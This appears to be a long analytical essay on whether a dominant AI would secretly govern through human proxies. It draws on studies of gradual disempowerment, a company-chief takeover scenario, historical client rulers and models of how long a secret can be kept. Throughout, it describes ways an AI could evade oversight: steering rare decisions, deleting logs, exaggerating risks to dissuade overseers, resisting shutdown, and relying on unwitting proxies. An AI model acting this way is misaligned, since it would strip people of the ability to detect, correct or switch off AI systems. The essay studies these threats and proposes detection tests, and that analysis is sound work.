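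The most serious doubt about this route is that powerful people watch closely for threats to their power. A minister could ask a different AI whether she was losing control, and an opposition party would have a strong motive to prove that she had. Both checks need at least one capable AI that answers honestly about this. They would fail if all the leading systems were copies of one model or cooperated with each other against their users. Ngo and colleagues think systems of human-level ability could collude in this way. A government would be harder to capture if it used several independently developed systems and kept some officials who worked without any of them.

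### Disempowerment that nobody plans

Humans could also become figureheads without any AI intending it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens largely because they need workers to pay taxes, police and soldiers to follow orders, and officials to apply the law. Each group can refuse to cooperate, which limits what a government can do even between elections. A state whose AI systems produced the wealth, staffed the security forces and interpreted the law would no longer face those limits. The paper compares such a state to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to listen less to citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

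Competition drives the change, because a government, army or company that replaces slow human administrators with AI gains an advantage over one that doesn't. Elections continue and humans remain "nominally" sovereign, but politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which people make individually reasonable decisions to delegate that together weaken the institutions through which they could change course. People constantly delegate while keeping the power to alter the rules, so delegation is not itself the problem. The loss of that power becomes permanent when people have no realistic way to take it back.

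This account reaches much the same result as the five premises but needs few of them. Nobody has to recruit proxies or hide a plan, because there may be no plan. The officials would be human proxies in the strict sense only if an AI was exercising power through them. They might instead be figureheads for many separate systems that pursue different aims, in which case the government would have no secret ruler.

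Critics can reply that human ownership and control need not disappear along with human labour. Shareholders can let an AI run a company while keeping the profits and the right to replace it, and selfish shareholders have good reason to insist on both. In a simple model, two rival companies each use AI. One tells its system to make the company as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that humans must stay in charge. If the condition slows the second company down and only the stronger company survives, humans lose control even though nobody wanted that. If both can survive, or if the condition is only a small handicap, the second company's owners keep their power. The argument therefore depends on how much human control handicaps an organisation and whether weaker competitors can survive, which may differ between a supermarket and an army.

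### Why would a dominant AI need acceptance?

The fifth premise faces a dilemma:

1. If an AI is strong enough to be dominant, human resistance cannot remove it, so it does not need people's acceptance.
2. If an AI needs acceptance because resistance could remove it, then humans can still overrule it, so it is not dominant.
3. So no AI is both dominant and in need of human proxies.

Bales argues more generally that a weak AI could not gain power over humans, and that a very strong one might have no reason to seek it, because it could do all the work itself and people would pose no threat to it. Only an AI in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two could take control of people and gain from doing so. If AI improves gradually, some system will probably pass through this zone, but Bales acknowledges that the zone may not exist. A hidden takeover also takes more time and effort than an open one,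 so an AI that could win quickly would have little reason to spend years acting through a president.

One reply, from another online essay, *the rational king*, is that a sudden open attack makes little sense for a careful AI whose dominance is not yet secure. When the AI first became capable of an attack, it would still run on hardware that people could switch off at the circuit breakers without understanding the AI. An attack would provoke the greatest human response while a response could still work. The AI would do better to act through people until it had spread beyond their reach.

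This reply is persuasive, but it shows only that an AI might become dominant with the help of proxies, not that it would keep them afterwards. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* accepts this, and expects an AI to discard its human helpers once they had built what it needed. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, the victorious systems at first give the surviving humans pleasant lives, but exterminate them after building an economy that needs no people.

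The other reply is that ruling by force uses up resources even when the ruler is certain to win. Britain conquered the emirates of northern Nigeria in the early twentieth century but governed through their emirs, because it had too little money and too few officials to replace them. A defeated population can still waste a ruler's resources for decades through sabotage, strikes and concealment, without threatening the ruler's position.

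The comparison with Britain holds only in part. An AI that could run several hundred million copies of itself would not be short of officials. It could also automate the police and army, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to reduce the need for consent. As an AI became more capable, suppressing people would therefore get easier, but so would managing proxies. The dilemma assumes that force becomes almost effortless while proxies are still hard to manage, which is not guaranteed.

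The fifth premise is most plausible for unwitting proxies. A dominant AI might well get rid of witting ones, because they want payment and can betray it. But keeping ministers who already hold office, ask for its advice and follow it would take almost no effort or money. Removing them would take work and alert people that something had changed.

The premise also leaves out the option of bargaining openly. Bales notes that countries often gain more from trade than from war, since war harms even the winner and the other side may retaliate. Humans under attack would use whatever AI they still controlled, and might ally with rival systems. An AI that wanted human labour or tolerance could openly pay for it. Rule through proxies would therefore have to be a better option than honest bargaining as well as force, and an AI with modest aims might find bargaining easier than governing anyone. Economic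 power can become a way of controlling people, as critics say of some international lenders, but that takes a further argument.

### The company chief behind the president

A figurehead with an AI in the background may be fronting for another person. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the head of the leading AI company secretly having its systems made loyal to him. The systems write better speeches for him and his allies than for other ambitious people, and they quietly promote good news about him. A politician close to him wins the US presidency in 2028 and makes him a special adviser.

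He then replaces the other presidential advisers with his own people until he resembles a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan in the name of an emperor. Chinese diplomats settle the division of space with him, and the two presidents meet afterwards to shake hands. Congress and the president may keep their offices far into the future but have no real power.

In this scenario, the president is a figurehead, but the ruler is a human who uses AI as his instrument. The scenario assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead and that its chief is hungry for power. Members of the AI Futures Project personally guess that the chance of a company chief using AI to become dictator is between 2 and 20 per cent, provided that AI itself does not take over.

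| Arrangement | Who in effect rules | What the office-holders know |
|---|---|---|
| Witting proxies | An AI | That they serve it |
| Unwitting proxies | An AI | That they take its advice |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps nobody | That the state relies on AI |
| Company chief | A person who controls an AI | That the chief has great influence |

The chief may be wrong about which row he is in. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI that serves him and an AI that exploits him before turning on him would look "basically identical from the outside". In both cases he gives orders, the AI carries them out and his power grows. If the AI is exploiting him, he is its unwitting proxy, operating behind a human figurehead.

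The difference test can show whether the chief or the AI is in control by finding out who prevails when their interests conflict. Ordinary orders don't help, because an AI that was using the chief would obey most of them. He has to give an order that such an AI would have strong reason to resist. For example, he could order every copy to stop running and let independent engineers inspect and retrain the system. People would have to confirm the shutdown by means the AI does not control, such as reading the electricity meters at the data centres. If the copies stop, he had control at least at that moment, but if they keep running or the shutdown keeps being postponed, he did not.

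A loyal AI might argue against the order for his own sake, so its objection doesn't show that it is in control. The test is whether it obeys when he insists. The same test works for a minister or a general. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a similar standard, treating human agency as the practical ability to set important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI.

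The test has a serious gap, because an AI that shapes what the chief wants may ensure that he never gives the order. In the scenario, members of a government oversight committee consider seizing more control over the AI, and it dissuades them by exaggerating the risks. Someone who does not rely on the AI for advice therefore has to choose the order. The chief also has a motive to avoid the test, since shutting down the AI would suspend his power and might end it. Outsiders cannot run the test without access to the data centres.

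Whether the chief or the AI is in control matters because the remedies differ. Courts can try a human usurper, but removing the chief would not solve the problem if the AI had been using him. The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent a human takeover by monitoring everyone at AI companies, including the chief. It expects that to be considerably easier than preventing AI systems from acquiring goals their makers did not intend.

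### Human control in form only

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he hopes to make this the core of a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also said elected governments must shape AI's future.

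A country governed by unwitting proxies could sign such a compact in good faith. It would have an elected government whose ministers approved every important decision, so a law requiring a human signature would change nothing there.

Burnham proposes four guardrails that require more than signatures. The first is that AI follows people's wishes, and that people can notice when it fails to and "step in". To do this, people need knowledge that does not come from the AI and the power to stop it. The other three are openness about risks, independent experts who can check that developers are managing them, and public confidence that AI does good. But a government could appear to meet the first guardrail by appointing a supervisor who relied on the AI's own reports, and the experts could depend on the same AI for their analysis.

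The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced systems for the government, plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards could require each government to show that it can step in, for example by switching off a system that a ministry relies on and running the ministry without it for a week.

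## Whether human proxies would stay loyal and undetected

The argument that a dominant AI would rule through people depends on the AI being able to keep its proxies obedient and the arrangement secret. If human proxies usually rebelled or confessed, governments would have less need to practise switching off their AI systems. Empires and occupying armies have often ruled through other people, so there is a good deal of evidence about obedience. Most of those arrangements were public, so evidence about secrecy has to come from elsewhere.

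### Loyal clients and popular ones

An occupying power that sets up a government wants it to survive without help, which takes public support, and to adopt policies that suit the occupier. The political scientist David Lake (2021), in *Why Statebuilding Didn't Work in Afghanistan*, argues that these aims conflict wherever the occupier and the population want different things, a problem he calls the *statebuilder's dilemma*. Leaders with strong support at home can defy the occupier, but those who obey it lose public support and then need its money and troops to stay in office.

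A client can fail its patron without turning against it, as Ashraf Ghani did in Afghanistan. American officials complained that Hamid Karzai, the country's first president after the 2001 invasion, was corrupt and ineffective. According to Lake, Karzai was diverting Western aid to build support in a divided country. The Obama administration pushed him out and settled on Ghani, a former World Bank official who had spent most of his career abroad. Ghani was far more Westernised but never won broad support. When American backing ended in August 2021, Afghan soldiers took off their uniforms and went home, and Ghani fled. Other factors, including Pakistan's long support for the Taliban, also contributed to the collapse.

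The dilemma gets worse the more the patron wants. The Munk School's *The Statebuilder's Dilemma*, a summary of Lake's book, treats West Germany and Japan after 1945 as exceptions because the population and the occupiers wanted much the same policies. By the same reasoning, an AI that only wanted its data centres left running could have proxies who were both obedient and popular, but an AI that wanted half a country's electricity would have to choose between obedient proxies and popular ones.

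Britain ruled much of its empire through local leaders for far longer than the United States managed in Afghanistan. Without excusing colonialism, Myerson (2019), in *State-Building Lessons from the British Empire*, attributes this to Britain's reliance on agents on the spot, who had full powers to make decisions and specialised in developing local politics. Such an agent can see which of the patron's demands a local leader could meet and survive. An AI could fill this role by putting a copy of itself in every district office.

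### Two masters

In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes, a political scientist at George Washington University, looked for general patterns among the governments that foreign powers have overthrown in the past two centuries. A review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, puts the number at about 120. Most commonly, the foreign power replaced one leader with another, and this kind of overthrow was also the most likely to lead to civil war, according to Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021). Leaders who came to office this way were more likely to lose it by "irregular" means, such as a coup or a revolt.

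Downes attributes this partly to *competing principals*, meaning that the new leader has to satisfy both the foreign patron and the population, and either can remove him. Two cases in the book show opposite ways to fail. Napoleon III of France installed an Austrian archduke, Maximilian, as emperor of Mexico in 1864. Maximilian depended on French troops, and when they left, his Mexican opponents captured and shot him. In 1997 Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila take power in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Many Congolese resented the foreign soldiers, and in 1998 Kabila ordered them out. Rwanda and Uganda then backed a new rebellion against him.

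Patrons also do not reliably get the obedience they want. A summary from Downes's own Institute for Security and Conflict Studies reports that regime change did not make later conflict between the intervening country and its target less likely. An essay for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, questions the statistics behind a similar finding in an article by Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke.

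These results probably exaggerate the difficulty an AI would face. Foreign powers find it easiest to topple governments in weak states, where any leader might soon fall, and PRIO's reviewer doubts the choice of cases. In Downes's other explanation, an invasion breaks up the defeated army, and its soldiers go home with their weapons and start an insurgency. This would not apply to an AI that gained influence over ministers already in office, because it would not have defeated an army.

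### An emperor who stayed and a king who went

Some lines of nominal rulers have lasted for centuries. In 1192 the Japanese military leader Minamoto no Yoritomo took the title of shogun. For most of the next 676 years the emperors performed rituals and granted titles in Kyoto, while others governed. The shoguns needed the emperor because his appointment made their power lawful, and they could tolerate him because he had few troops and little money. For much of the thirteenth century the shogun was a figurehead too, and regents from the Hōjō family made the decisions.

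The shoguns' control was never complete. A figurehead whose approval makes a ruler legitimate can also legitimize the ruler's enemies. Go-Toba, a retired emperor, raised an army against the shogunate in 1221 and lost. Another emperor, Go-Daigo, helped overthrow it in 1333 and governed for about three years before a new line of shoguns took over. Opponents of the last shogunate rallied behind the emperor in the 1860s and ended it in his name in 1868.

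Among the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, the real holder of power eventually took the title of king. By about 700 the Merovingian kings had lost most of their power to their chief officials, the mayors of the palace. One mayor, Charles Martel, governed without a king from 737. After Charles died, his sons Pepin and Carloman faced revolts, and in 743 they put a Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne, probably to make their rule look more lawful. In 751 Pepin sent Childeric to a monastery and became king himself.

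According to annals written decades later, under Pepin's family, Pepin asked Pope Zachary whether it was right for kings to have no power. The pope supposedly replied that the man who had the power should be called king. An earlier mayor, Grimoald, had put his own son on the throne in the 650s without papal backing, and rival nobles had Grimoald killed. Pepin seems to have needed a Merovingian king only until he had another source of legitimacy. If people came to accept rule by machines, an AI might likewise stop using proxies and govern openly.

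Neither arrangement was secret. Powerful people in Japan knew who governed, and so did the Frankish nobles. The two cases show that a figurehead can be useful to a ruler even when the elite understand the arrangement, but they are not evidence of how long a secret one would go unnoticed.

### What an AI could do that a foreign patron could not

Karzai could make deals without Americans listening, but an AI that managed a president's phone, diary and correspondence might notice a plot while the president was still planning it. Constant surveillance would help against disobedience, but it would not help if the proxy was loyal but unpopular with the public.

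If an AI could predict voters' reactions more accurately than any rival adviser, it could look for policies that served its own aims and were also popular. This would ease the statebuilder's dilemma, but only where such policies exist. If the AI wants a valley for solar panels and the farmers there want to keep farming, persuasion may not reconcile the two aims.

An AI could also have a trained successor ready for every proxy, whereas Washington took years to replace Karzai. But a popular leader's supporters don't automatically back the successor, so replacing proxies often would erode the public support that made them useful. A run of unexplained resignations would also attract attention.

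The most important difference may be that the AI could stay hidden, whereas Afghans could see American soldiers. People can't resent a president for having a patron they don't know about, although they may still dislike what she does. Secrecy would therefore make proxies easier to keep in office, but if the patron were exposed, a popular president would suddenly have the same problems as Ghani or Maximilian.

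### How long people keep secrets

A simple model can estimate how hard secrecy would be. Suppose that *N* people know that they serve an AI, and that each has a chance *p* of revealing it in any year, whether out of guilt, through carelessness or for money. If these chances are independent, the probability that everyone keeps the secret for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). For a given *p*, the risk of exposure therefore depends only on *N* × *t*, so it is the same for ten people over two years as for two people over ten years.

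| People who know | Chance the secret lasts five years if *p* = 1% | If *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 98% |
| 20 | 37% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.7% |

Replacing proxies makes the secret harder to keep, because the former ones still know it. Suppose an AI has 20 proxies who know they serve it, and it replaces five of them at the end of each year. By the fifth year, 40 people know. At *p* = 1%, the chance of keeping the secret for all five years is 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if no one is replaced. The AI could have the former proxies killed, but the others would notice and might become more likely to talk.

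Nobody has measured *p* for a secret like this. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) estimated *p* from three American scandals: PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and calculated the risk per person from that.

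| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest plausible *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Using the lowest leak rate per person, Grimes calculated that 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 per cent risk of exposure, and 125 could keep one for a century. The five-year limit drops to about 42 people with the FBI rate, and to one person at 1 per cent a year. An AI's chances of hiding proxies who know they are working for it would therefore depend heavily on the leak rate, which varies 60-fold between Grimes's own examples.

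The paper's formula differs slightly from the simple one because it assumes that damaging leaks occur at a rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* a year, which cannot exceed one. The two formulas give nearly the same answers for small groups, but the cap produces odd results for large ones. Under the paper's formula, a secret known to a billion people would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year.

*Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published five weeks after the original paper, fixed a different mistake. The original formula multiplied the time elapsed by the current rate of leaks, which works only if the number of conspirators stays the same. When conspirators died off, the formula made the total chance of exposure fall, as if an exposed secret could become hidden again. The corrected formula adds up the risk over the whole period. Grimes said the conclusions still held because they assumed a constant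 number of conspirators. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments*, the economist Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had published methods in 1972 for handling risks that change over time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the version of the corrected formula for growing groups, which also suits an AI with a growing number of former proxies.

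### What the critics of the model found

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the sample may make people look worse at keeping secrets than they are, which would make *p* too high. Grimes also counted the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer people would have known about PRISM, and this overcount makes *p* too low. There is no way to tell which error is larger.

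Hagen also disputes the dates for Tuskegee. Grimes counted from 1947, when penicillin had become an effective treatment, but the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. The secret was also unusual because the researchers published their results in medical journals.

A more serious problem is that Grimes assumes any leak ends the secret. An AT&T technician, Mark Klein, reported in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. At Tuskegee, Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the study before he succeeded in 1972.

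The simple model can allow for this by counting only the leaks that people believe. If one leak in ten is convincing, a 1 per cent risk of talking becomes a 0.1 per cent risk of exposure, and a hundred proxies have a 61 per cent chance of lasting five years instead of less than 1 per cent. A minister who announced that an AI was secretly running the government would sound deluded, so the believable share could be very small. The AI could reduce that share further by paying each proxy through a different front, so that nobody could prove more than one case of bribery. But leaks are not really independent. A second minister with the same story would make the first more credible, and might encourage a third.

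### Secrets that nobody knows

Unwitting proxies, who follow an AI's advice without realising that it controls them, cannot confess to it. Grimes accepts that only people who know about a deception count towards *N*. If *N* is zero, (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*) equals one, so under the formula the secret lasts for ever. But the formula covers only exposure by insiders. A journalist or a foreign intelligence service could still discover the control from traces the AI left.

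The most obvious sign that officials were acting as proxies for an AI would be a pattern in their decisions. Suppose that 40 finance ministers each choose between two equally defensible tax rules, and 36 choose the one that a widely used AI prefers. If each had chosen at random, the chance of at least 36 choosing that rule would be less than one in ten million. Something has influenced them, but it could be a popular economics textbook rather than the AI. Comparing countries that use different AI systems would help to separate these explanations, unless the systems were cooperating.

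Ministers may follow an AI's advice because it is good, so its influence over them would not prove that it was ruling them either. Investigators could learn more from decisions where the AI would gain and voters would lose, such as those about electricity supplies, the approval of data centres, and rules about who may inspect or switch off AI systems. If ministers reliably sided with the AI against independent experts on these questions, it would be stronger evidence of AI rule than thousands of agreements about tax.

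An AI could try to hide by interfering only rarely. If it steered one decision in fifty and gave honest advice on the rest, its overall record would look excellent. It could also delete logs. Physical traces would be harder to remove, because computing uses electricity and new data centres are visible from the air. People would still need to find out what the computers were for from someone other than the AI.

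### What exposure would change

Proof of the arrangement would not by itself remove a dominant AI, which by definition nobody can overrule. It would matter if it came before the AI was fully dominant, or if so many people stopped cooperating that the AI's rule became harder to maintain.

The economist Timur Kuran explains in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) why widespread objections may not lead to resistance. People hide opinions that are risky to express, and many will speak only after enough others have. Ten officials in a ministry might all privately object to taking orders from an AI. One would refuse even if nobody else did, another once one colleague had, another once two had, and so on up to the last, who would wait for nine. The first refusal would set off all the others, and the ministry would stop work.

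Suppose that the official who was waiting for one colleague to refuse now waits for two. The boldest official refuses alone, and the ministry carries on, even though all ten still object and only one has become slightly more cautious. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. A population that seems contented might be close to revolt or nowhere near it. A human ruler finds this as hard to tell as everyone else does, but an AI that read people's private messages might know before the people themselves did.

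Michael Chwe, a political scientist, argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that how people learn something affects whether they can act on it together. They need *common knowledge*, which means that each person knows the news, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know this too, and so on. A live television broadcast can create common knowledge because viewers realise that millions of others are watching, but ten million private emails with the same contents may not. If most people got their news from personal AI assistants, an AI that could not suppress a story might still weaken its effect, since nobody would know what other people's assistants had told them.

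Delay helps the AI because the country grows more dependent on it. After a year, the country might return to its old methods with some inconvenience. After twenty years, the AI may run the hospitals, the payment system and the power grid, and few people may remember how to run them without it. Officials who discovered that they all objected could still reasonably decide that removing the AI would kill more people than leaving it in place. The publicity test asks whether people would accept the arrangement if they knew how it worked. The officials' decision would not mean that the arrangement passed this test, because by then they would have no real alternative.

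### A ruler who needs fewer people

Refusing to cooperate works only against a ruler who needs cooperation. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson and colleagues argue in Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI workers could remove that need. The ruler could then ignore a strike and even replace the loyal supporters who helped with the takeover.

Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about a human leader who uses AI to seize power, and the machines they describe are much more advanced than today's. Their reasoning applies equally to an AI that seizes power for itself. Such an AI would not have to automate a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

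Automation would reduce the number of proxies an AI needed. As long as soldiers and officials were human, it might need cooperative people throughout the chain of command, including generals, police chiefs and judges. Once machines did their work, it might need only the few people whom the public and foreign governments expect to see. If the number of proxies who knew the secret fell from 300 to 10, the chance of keeping it for five years would rise from 22 to 95 per cent, assuming each had a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it each year.

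The same change would make proxies less useful. It would make no difference to robot soldiers whether an order came from a president or an AI. Proxies would therefore be most useful when the AI needed many of them and the secret was hardest to keep.

Machines might refuse too, if their developers trained them to. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends such training, and also that armies buy AI systems from several independent suppliers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave. In that document, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such training could restore part of the check that human soldiers provide, but it would fail if the dominant AI could retrain the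 other systems or persuade them to cooperate.

Automation would also weaken the proxies' bargaining position, which depends on the AI needing their work. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that cares nothing for people but wants something they produce, such as zinc. However strong the AI is, it cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. If people threaten to produce only what they need to survive, the AI can do better by paying them in advance than by robbing them.

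A proxy provides public trust, so a president whom people believe can threaten to stop speaking for the AI. An unpopular president has little to withhold, so the proxies with the most bargaining power are again the hardest to control. But Thompson's argument depends on the AI wanting something that only people can supply. If machines mine the zinc and robots enforce the law, miners and presidents have little bargaining power.

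Proxies who knew they were acting for the AI and foresaw this would have good reason to break with it early, while the soldiers and power-station crews were still human. An AI that expected that would have good reason to rely on people who didn't know they were its proxies.
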